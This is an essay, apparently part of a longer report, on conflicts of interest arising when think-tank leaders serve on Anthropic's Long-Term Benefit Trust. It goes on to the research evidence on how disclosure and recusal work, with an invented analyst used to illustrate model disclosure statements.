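An analyst who sells her shares in a company may still have other reasons to go easy on it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, hold no Anthropic shares, but since 2023 they have included the heads of three think tanks that study AI policy (RAND, CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment) and a fellow at a fourth, Brookings. RAND's chief executive gave up his seat after about three months to avoid conflicts with RAND's work. The chief executive of CNAS took a seat in 2025 and kept it.

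### How the trust works

In an ordinary American company, only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in September 2023, it argued that this leaves out people who never deal with the company, such as members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could legally weigh the public's interests against profit. But if they chose not to, only shareholders could hold them to account, and Anthropic wanted somebody else to have the power to replace them.

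The trustees' power comes from a special class of share, Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its flotation, Class T has no economic rights and generally no vote on ordinary shareholder matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one director out of five. By the flotation they could elect four out of seven, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The founders have a majority of the general shareholder votes through a special share of their own, and that majority also decides who fills the other three seats.

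The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, before the flotation, the trustees had filled only three of their four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the forum user loops (2026). The board could therefore split three against three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie. The directors the trustees had chosen to oversee him could not outvote him without another director's support.

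*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence Anthropic by choosing directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

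Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They earn "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year", according to an unnamed source quoted in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). The same source said trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

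The trust's original terms let a large supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now do so.

Outsiders could not check the trust's terms against the documents until late October 2026, so researchers at RAND, Carnegie and CNAS could not look up what their own leaders had agreed to do for Anthropic. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the terms as undisclosed. It also reported that the trust can block important decisions, whereas Anthropic and its lawyers had mentioned only a right to advance notice of some of them. Four days later, Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including the trust and founder agreements,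 according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

### What remains when trustees hold no shares

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested". This is fair with regard to shares but generous with regard to pay. Suppose a trustee earns $300,000 a year, and Congress passes a testing rule that reduces Anthropic's value by 4%. An analyst with $1.5 million in shares would lose $60,000, while the trustee would lose nothing. But a trustee who lost her seat would lose $300,000 a year, five times the analyst's loss.

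So the pay gives her little reason to care about the share price and a good reason to stay on friendly terms with her fellow trustees, who decide whether she keeps her seat. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive on appointments, presumably including renewals. She might worry about a think-tank paper that embarrassed those people even if it did not affect the company's value.

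Trustees also have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose, which is to make sure that Anthropic balances its shareholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This duty governs how a trustee uses her powers over the board, but doesn't oblige her to defend Anthropic in her other work. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, take action to enforce the trust. A trustee who worries about being sued therefore has to think first about Anthropic and its investors.

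Access to the company's secrets creates a different problem. Trustees may ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic can refuse some requests, such as to protect its customers' confidential data. Suppose a researcher at a trustee's think tank had drafted a paper in March 2026 saying that no AI model could find security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Anthropic had such a model, Claude Mythos, but did not reveal this until April. A trustee who knew about Mythos would have had to either break a confidence or let the think tank publish a claim they knew was wrong.

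A trustee also shares some responsibility for what Anthropic does. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and any serious paper on voluntary safety commitments now has to discuss that decision. A think-tank head who was a trustee that February would find it hard to review such a paper impartially, whatever advice he had given.

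### Matheny and Christiano

The table shows the five trustees whose policy work overlapped with Anthropic's business, and where each stood in October 2026.

| Trustee | Other post on joining | Joined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND | September 2023 | Left in December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | Left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute |
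| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of CNAS | June 2025 | Still a trustee |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | Left in August 2026 for a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow at Brookings | July 2026 | Still a trustee |

Matheny resigned as a trustee to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, but the two roles already overlapped heavily. He was a trustee in October 2023, when he told RAND staff that their work had influenced federal policy. For a short time, he helped to oversee an AI company while leading an institution that was advising the White House on rules for AI companies.

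He was right to leave without waiting for evidence that the trust had affected RAND's work, because such evidence would have been very hard to find. But his resignation couldn't remove the doubt about the autumn of 2023. The best time to deal with the conflict was before he accepted the seat, since RAND was already working on AI policy that spring.

Christiano had less choice about leaving the trust. He left to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body whose job included testing the most advanced models, some of them made by Anthropic. Section 208, the criminal law on officials' conflicts of interest, treats the financial interests of any organisation that an official serves as a trustee as the official's own. Any pay he continued to draw as a trustee would also have been a financial interest, even though a lawyer might have argued that the trust itself had none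 in Anthropic because its shares paid nothing. The public would also hardly have accepted a government tester who helped choose Anthropic's directors.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Within three years he had helped oversee two leading rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had worked for the government in between. His inside knowledge of Anthropic was more than two years old by then, so it was probably of little use to OpenAI. His career mainly shows how few people companies and governments trust to judge whether a model is safe. If they all want the same experts, each will keep hiring people with ties to the others.

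### Richard Fontaine and the staff of CNAS

Fontaine's case differs from most conflicts of interest in AI policy because the people it could affect most, CNAS researchers, have no ties to Anthropic themselves. They write about chip exports, military uses of AI and the regulation of advanced models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three.

Suppose a junior researcher at CNAS drafts a paper arguing that the Pentagon depends too much on Anthropic. She owns no shares and has never worked for an AI company. But she knows that Fontaine, who heads CNAS, helps choose Anthropic's directors and has a large say in CNAS's budget and promotions. She may cut her most critical paragraph before anyone else reads it. Fontaine would never learn of the cut, and because the researcher has nothing to disclose, a reader who looked her up would find no conflict of interest.

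Nothing on the public record suggests that Fontaine tells CNAS researchers what to conclude. CNAS could cite its 2023 statement that it takes no institutional positions to rebut such a charge, but the statement does little to address the worry that researchers might censor themselves, since they could do that even at an institution with no official views. A confident researcher might instead be harder on Anthropic to prove that her boss doesn't influence her, and Fontaine might stay away from papers on the company altogether.

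Mentioning the trust in Fontaine's biography would help people who read his work. To reach everyone else, CNAS would need to mention his seat in every paper that bears on Anthropic or its competitors, whoever wrote it. The Carnegie Endowment did roughly this for an individual author when it disclosed Holden Karnofsky's household interests in his paper and on his staff page. Doing this for a chief executive is more awkward because the notice would appear on a large share of the institution's AI work, but his conflict of interest does extend to that work.

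### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment when he became a trustee. In 2025 he had helped lead a group of experts that advised California on rules for the most powerful AI models. He served on the trust for about seven months, during which he helped choose Anthropic's board. In August 2026 he became the company's first chief global affairs officer, working under its chief executive.

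The rule against owning shares is of limited use if a trustee can go straight from the trust to a senior job at Anthropic. A trustee who hopes to join the company can expect shares later, and he is more likely to get the job if its executives like him. Other trustees may never have wanted a job there, but after August 2026 they all knew that one was possible. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for auditors who make such a move. Trustees have more power than auditors, so the case for making them wait is at least as strong.

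None of this shows that Cuéllar was seeking a job. In a statement Anthropic published when he joined the trust, he praised the company's leaders for "a genuine commitment to thinking deeply about the societal implications" of their work. New trustees and directors nearly always say something similar, so the statement is poor evidence of anything. It would still have been uncomfortable for a Carnegie scholar writing a critical paper about Anthropic at the time, because her president had just publicly vouched for the people she was criticising.

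Carnegie's readers would benefit most from knowing when Cuéllar and Anthropic first discussed the job. If they discussed it while he still ran Carnegie, he was for a time leading research on an industry he hoped to join. A federal official in that position would have had to stay out of decisions affecting his prospective employer. Carnegie had some experience of the problem because Karnofsky had made the same move.

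### Bernanke at Brookings

Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgement would help the company anticipate how advanced AI affects workers and economies.

His tie is much easier to manage than Fontaine's or Cuéllar's. He is a fellow at Brookings and doesn't run it, so other scholars there needn't worry about his opinion of them when they write about Anthropic, though a young economist might still hesitate to annoy a Nobel laureate. Brookings also has a suitable rule that requires its scholars to disclose outside roles like this one in publications directly related to those roles.

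The difficulty is in the words "directly relate". A paper by Bernanke on how to regulate Anthropic would obviously qualify. A paper on whether AI will cause mass unemployment should also count, even if it discusses only employment statistics and never names an AI company. Anthropic earns its money when businesses use its models for work that people used to do, and Congress may one day tax or restrict that use. Someone reading a reassuring paper on jobs would want to know that its author is paid to help oversee a company that sells the technology.

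### The case for recruiting think-tank leaders

Anthropic designed the trust for rare and extreme events and does not expect trustees to interfere in ordinary business. Its examples of what they might do include making sure that managers test future models for catastrophic risks and protect them from theft by foreign governments. People who understand such threats tend to work on policy, so if the trustees excluded anyone with a policy post, they would lose many of the candidates who could judge Anthropic's security plans.

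A demanding job elsewhere can also make a trustee more independent. Someone who runs a think tank has a salary and a reputation that don't depend on Anthropic, so he can resign in protest and lose only his trustee's pay. A retired academic who relies on that pay may be more reluctant to resign. A think-tank leader also risks his reputation if Anthropic behaves badly while he is meant to be watching it.

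These are reasonable arguments for choosing experts, but the trust can choose experts who don't also run institutions that advise governments on AI. In October 2026 the trustees appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He has a secure job and some knowledge of national security, and no think-tank staff have to wonder what he will think of their papers on Anthropic. The trust gave up some expertise in AI policy by choosing him, though perhaps not much, since it could still ask people like Fontaine for advice without giving them a seat.

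### The critics' case

Some critics think Anthropic gains more from the trustees' reputations than the public gains from their oversight. In *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, Stan (2026) called Bernanke a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

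Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from the usual requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

Mowshowitz thinks the choice of trustees makes the trust look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership in October 2026 supports his view. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees were Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. All are accomplished, but none made his name in AI safety research, as the former trustee Christiano had. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust has kept the people whose other jobs create conflicts in policy research and has not replaced Christiano, whose expertise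 was closest to its purpose.

Other scholars fear instead that guardians of a company's mission may have too much power. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, such guardians can harm investors and achieve the reverse of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, but they must consult the company first, and enough shareholders can override them.

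Whether Fontaine's seat justifies the conflict of interest it creates for CNAS depends heavily on how much power the trust has. If he can stop Anthropic from doing something reckless, the public may gain more from his seat than it loses through a few timid CNAS papers. If the founders and employees can overrule him whenever it matters, CNAS has accepted the same conflict for little public benefit. The trust's defenders therefore can't answer worries about CNAS by pointing out that trustees have limited powers, because that makes the seat harder to justify.

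### Why similar roles ended differently

Matheny and Fontaine both ran think tanks that advised Washington on AI, yet Matheny left the trust after three months and Fontaine was still there after sixteen. The seriousness of their conflicts doesn't explain the difference very well. In 2023 the trustees could elect one director of a young company, but by 2026 they could elect a majority of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If Matheny's seat was incompatible with running a policy institution, Fontaine's should be even less compatible.

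The way the two think tanks earn their money is a better explanation. RAND runs several research centres for the federal government, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts, requires such centres to be free from organisational conflicts of interest. A chief executive with a duty to an AI company could have lost RAND work, or at least forced it to explain itself to the agencies that pay it. CNAS is much smaller and has no comparable centres. Christiano left the trust because he was entering government, where the law is even stricter.

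The timing may have mattered too. Matheny resigned a month after the OpenAI board crisis, when people in the field had just seen Helen Toner's two roles conflict. Politico had published its investigation of RAND's main AI donor that October. By June 2025 neither was in the news, and a think-tank leader was less likely to face hard questions about joining Anthropic's trust.

The trust does not seem to have applied a consistent standard. It accepted the sitting heads of RAND, CNAS and Carnegie, all of which advised on AI, and left them and their employers to decide what was acceptable. The trustees could set a standard, since they elect new members and vote on one another's terms every year. They could, for example, decline to appoint anyone who runs an institution that advises governments on AI, and bar trustees from taking a job at Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust. They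 still had one seat to fill when Stubbs joined.

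## What disclosure and recusal achieve

Institutions most often handle conflicts of interest by disclosing them. They hope readers will trust the advice a little less and the adviser will take more care because readers know. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly with volunteers and small sums of money, and disclosure has worked less well than most conflict policies seem to assume.

### Coins in a jar

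The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In it, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played either estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

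Estimators earned up to $5 a round for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. For about half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. All the advisers also wrote down their own best estimate, and could earn up to $2 for getting it right, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they recommended. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the averages.

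| Average per round | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators seem to have discounted the advice somewhat more after reading the disclosure, but by less than $2.50, while the advisers' suggestions had risen by $4. The estimators' guesses became less accurate, and they earned 34 cents less per round while the advisers earned 36 cents more. Both earnings differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

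Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel that it is acceptable to mislead an estimator who has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) supports the second reason with a later study, in which people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

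Students tended to underestimate the value of the coin jars. Even advisers with no conflict suggested $1.68 too little on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. This is probably why estimators did about as well with advisers whose conflict was secret as with advisers who had none. A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict. In 2019 Sah repeated the house-price experiment and found that advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. But she found little or no harm to the people they advised, according to FORRT's record of replications, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on the people they advise.

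The students who gave inflated advice were anonymous and knew it was inflated, whereas a policy analyst signs her paper and usually believes it, which should help. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore did not think that disclosure always hurts the people it is meant to protect, according to a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. However, Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments with more encouraging results are often unrealistic, because they make it far too obvious that the adviser is lying. Readers of policy papers rarely get such a clear signal.

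### When advisers can refuse the conflict

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. Each adviser then advised someone who could see only nine of the dots, and earned most if that person's guess was at least 100 too high. Advisers who couldn't avoid this arrangement overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it, so disclosure backfired as it had with the coins.

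In the next experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 for an accurate guess or $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they knew the other person would be told. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to eight, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who turned down the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave an ethical reason for their choice.

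A third experiment let some advisers choose whether to disclose. Of these, 23% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 39% when there was no disclosure. But the experimenters told people when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, whereas readers of a think-tank paper usually see no statement and can't tell whether the author had no conflict or chose not to disclose one. A think tank could easily fix this by printing a line about company ties in every AI paper, even when the author has none.

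These results suggest that disclosure should work best on ties an analyst has not yet formed, such as a consulting contract or a seat on a company's advisory board. It is much less promising for a past job or a husband's shares. Sah (2023) notes in *The paradox of disclosure* that advisers are more likely to refuse a conflict if they know when it is offered that they will have to disclose it.

An institution's culture may also affect whether disclosure reduces bias. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought their profession put clients first, and increased it where they thought the profession put self-interest first. A disclosure form can't create the first kind of culture, which is presumably the kind think tanks want.

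### What the people receiving advice do

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow bad advice, even though they trust it less. In an experiment by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), advisers gained if others chose the worse of two lotteries. Among people advised to choose the worse lottery, 52% did so when they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did so when the adviser told them about it. They trusted the advice less but followed it because they didn't want to deprive the adviser of a reward. Sah also reports that people worry about seeming to accuse an adviser of bias. The pressure was much weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict, or when people could change their minds after the adviser had left.

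This is relevant to private briefings, where analysts give much of their policy advice. Karnofsky said he often disclosed his conflict at the start of meetings. That was honest, but a congressional aide may find it awkward to show suspicion in person. The think tank could send the disclosure in writing beforehand. The pressure is probably weaker in Washington than in the laboratory, since an aide doesn't have to decide on the spot and the analyst seldom gains anything immediately.

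Disclosure can also make an adviser look more expert. Sah describes an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon discuss treatments for prostate cancer. When he admitted that surgeons are biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't. In AI policy, "formerly at OpenAI" is both a disclosure and a credential, and many readers will notice only the credential.

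Disclosure sometimes has hardly any effect. The Cleveland Clinic sent some patients a letter before their appointments disclosing that their doctor had industry ties worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of these patients knew about the ties, but they trusted their doctors about as much as patients who had received an ordinary letter did. Legislators may respond differently, though, because they can consult another think tank more easily than sick people can find another doctor.

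Even expert readers may not adjust their judgments when they see a disclosure. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. They randomly chose which reviewers would see the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Reviewers who saw them gave an average score of 2.74 on a five-point scale, and those who didn't gave 2.70. Even for papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

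The reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given with or without the declarations, the reviewers again gave almost the same scores. Leaving the score alone may sometimes have been right, since a paper by a conflicted author can be sound. The reviewers may also not have known what to do with the information. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the trial, the journal's editor-in-chief, Michael Callaham, says that even experienced reviewers usually cannot describe a specific way to respond to a conflict.

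Readers can also discount too much. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied conflicted advisers who give good advice, and Sah warns that disclosure may lead people to reject it. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people weighed conflicted advice properly only when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could easily see the bias in the conflicted advice. A think tank could meet some of these conditions by publishing a short response from an unconflicted analyst alongside a conflicted author's paper, but it could not make the bias obvious.

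### The rules that apply to AI policy work

Disclosure rules matter most when someone other than the analyst reads the declarations and acts on them. The rules at Brookings and RAND, for US House witnesses, and for the EU AI Act's scientific panel differ greatly on this.

RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) is the strictest, but it covers only research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of American health agencies. It would cover a RAND study of AI and biological weapons if the National Institutes of Health paid for it, but not if Coefficient Giving did. A general conflict policy covers RAND's other work, and RAND says it relies on staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure.

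The US House's "Truth in Testimony" rule requires hearing witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and foreign payments on a form. They must also state whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The EU has a panel of experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Act requires these experts to be independent of any AI provider and to publish a declaration of interests.

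| Rules | Shares that count automatically | Who is told | Who decides | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | More than 5% of a company | A vice-president and the general counsel | The same two people | No routine check |
| RAND, health-agency research | More than $5,000 | RAND, through an online form | The general counsel's office | Screening every quarter |
| US House witnesses | None | The committee and the public | Nobody | No routine check |
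| EU scientific panel | The Act sets no figure | The public | The AI Office | The AI Office must set up procedures |

The share thresholds produce strange results. Almost no analyst could own enough of Anthropic to reach Brookings' threshold, but 61 shares at the listing price would have met the one in RAND's health-research rule. A House witness with $1.5 million of Anthropic shares and no role at the company could complete the form truthfully without mentioning them, while an unpaid adviser with no shares would have to declare her position.

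RAND researchers must also declare the interests of a spouse or domestic partner, dependent children and anyone else in the household. Brookings counts the interests of immediate family, but only those the scholar knows about. The House form asks about the witness's own roles, so someone in Karnofsky's position would not have to mention his wife's company.

Brookings has better rules on outside work. New staff must complete a form within ten days of starting, update it within 30 days of taking on a new activity, and resubmit it every year. Outside authors must also declare their conflicts. A scholar's public page should normally list a relevant role for at least a year after it ends, which helps readers who find an older paper. In rare cases, the general counsel may waive public disclosure for legal, safety or national security reasons.

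In RAND's quarterly screening, administrators compare the interests that researchers have declared with the companies and industries a project could affect. They may notice that a holding declared in January matters to a project that began in June, but they can't find shares that nobody declared. If RAND later discovers an undeclared interest, it must review the work for bias within 120 days and tell the funding agency if it finds any. This gives researchers a reason to be truthful, but the review happens only if somebody discovers the interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties behind many papers on social media whose authors had declared none.

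How a think tank applies its rules matters as much as their wording. The Carnegie Endowment disclosed Karnofsky's household interests, but gave no amounts and did not say whether anyone had limited his work because of them. CSET left Helen Toner's OpenAI board seat out of both summaries of *Decoding Intentions*, and many busy officials would read only the summaries.

### A job at Google and a transparency ranking

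*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually informative disclosure. The index scores 13 AI companies, including Google, on 100 indicators of how much each reveals about its models, such as the data it trains them on and how people use them. Kevin Klyman, a Stanford researcher and one of four equal lead contributors, took a job at Google before the paper came out.

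A footnote on the first page gives Klyman's employer and the month he started, October 2025. It adds that the team had finished all the scores before then, that Klyman did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani had independently reviewed his contributions. Readers can see which parts of the work came before the job, and whom to ask about the review.

The footnote would be even better if it included the date when Klyman and Google first discussed the job. People usually talk to an employer for weeks or months before they start, so he may have been scoring Google while hoping to work there. The footnote also leaves out whether the review changed anything. Bommasani was also one of the lead contributors, so he was independent of Google but not of the project.

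The scoring method makes these gaps less serious. The indicators come with written criteria, so an outsider can check whether what Google had published earned each point. Google's score had also fallen by six points since 2024, which one would not expect from someone trying to please a future employer, although Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell further, by 29 and 14 points. Readers of a paper that recommends a law have nothing like this list of 100 indicators to check it against, so they need the missing dates more.

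Medical journals already ask for this kind of detail. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, asks authors to describe any steps they took to stop their conflicts from influencing the trial. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* asks the same of people who review other studies. Its example is a reviewer who did not assess one of the studies for bias because they had written it.

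### Two disclosures for the same analyst

Take Dana again, the invented analyst with shares in Larch and a seat on its advisory board. Suppose that she also used to work there, and that she is about to publish her paper on the testing bill. A vague disclosure might read:

> The author has professional and financial relationships with companies in the AI sector.

This is true, and it would satisfy some editors. But it would be just as true of someone who once gave a paid talk at Google and owns an index fund. An informative version might read:

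> Dana Reyes worked at Larch from May 2021 to June 2024. She owns Larch shares worth between $250,000 and $500,000, about a third of her household's savings. Since January 2025 she has sat on Larch's advisory board, which pays her $20,000 a year. The bill would cost Larch money but might cost its smaller rivals more. Reyes told her research director about these ties on 3 August 2026, before work began. Omar Haddad, who has no ties to an AI company, chose the policy options and wrote the recommendations. Larch did not see a draft. Reyes will leave the advisory board on 31 December 2026 but is keeping her shares.

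The range protects some of Dana's privacy while showing that the money matters to her. The proportion of her savings is useful because $300,000 means much less to a multimillionaire than to most researchers. The sentence about rivals shows readers that her shares could bias her in either direction. Readers also know to look hardest at the sections she wrote, such as her estimate of what testing would cost, and can worry less about the recommendations.

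The long version reveals a good deal about Dana's finances and takes up space on a page that most people skim. The think tank could put the first two sentences beside her name and the rest at the end. Judging by the trial with peer reviewers, many readers would ignore the disclosure anyway, and it might influence Dana more than them. If she had known in January 2025 that every paper would mention the $20,000, she might have turned down the advisory board, as many advisers did in the dots experiment.

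### What a working recusal needs

Recusal has an advantage over disclosure because readers don't have to work out how much to discount. If Dana does not work on the paper, her shares can't influence its wording. But "Dana stays out of Larch matters" is too vague to follow. A paper on Larch's main competitor could affect the value of her shares without mentioning Larch. Her director needs to write down which companies, subjects and tasks the recusal covers, and when it ends. The tasks need to be listed because Dana could influence a paper by choosing its topic, picking its author, commenting on a draft or briefing officials about it.

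Someone else has to set those limits, because Dana is a poor judge of whether her own conflict matters. At RAND, the general counsel's office decides whether a health researcher has a conflict, and managers then draw up a plan with the researcher, which can range from public disclosure to removal from part of the project. Setting limits is harder when the head of the institution has the conflict. At Brookings, the chair of the board decides about the president's outside activities after consulting the chair of the audit committee. CNAS needs a similar arrangement for Richard Fontaine's seat on Anthropic's trust, since his staff can't comfortably tell him which papers to avoid.

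A written record lets others check later whether people kept to the arrangement. It should give the date, the limits, the person who took over and any exceptions. If a journalist asks in 2028 whether Dana influenced a 2026 paper, her director may have left, and without a record the think tank would have only her word. RAND must keep its health researchers' disclosures and conflict plans for at least three years after the final spending report on a grant.

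In a small field, the hardest part of recusal is often finding a colleague who can do the work. Omar needs to understand model testing well enough to notice a weak proposal, and he should not depend on Dana for his next promotion. If he knows less than she does, he can send her factual questions in writing and keep her answers on file. She might explain how Larch tests for dangerous abilities, if no confidentiality agreement prevents it, while he decides whether the law should require those tests. This keeps some of her expertise but also lets her influence the paper, so he should check her important claims with someone else.

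### When the tie covers the whole field

Suppose Dana plans ten papers for next year. Two are about Larch, and six deal with licensing, testing, chip exports or legal liability, all of which could change Larch's costs or sales. The other two, on the history of nuclear inspections and on how Congress hires technical staff, have little to do with its business. If she recuses herself only from the papers about Larch, she will still write six that could affect her wealth. If she recuses herself from all eight, she will do little of the AI policy work her think tank pays her to do.

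Karnofsky's position at Carnegie was close to this, since he was there to work on safety commitments by companies like his wife's. A recusal broad enough to deal with the conflict would have ruled out most of his work. In a case like that, the institution has to decide, preferably before hiring, whether it wants the person on those terms.

Dana could instead sell her shares and leave the advisory board. If an analyst's conflict comes from a marriage or a past job, her think tank could add a co-author who has no ties and a real say over the recommendations, or ask an outside critic to review them. It would still need to disclose the tie.

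Recusal can also help the company being studied. Former employees and directors often know the most about its weaknesses, and if they all stay out of papers about it, the remaining analysts may miss problems an insider would have noticed. If every former OpenAI employee and director stayed silent about the company on principle, OpenAI would face much less scrutiny.
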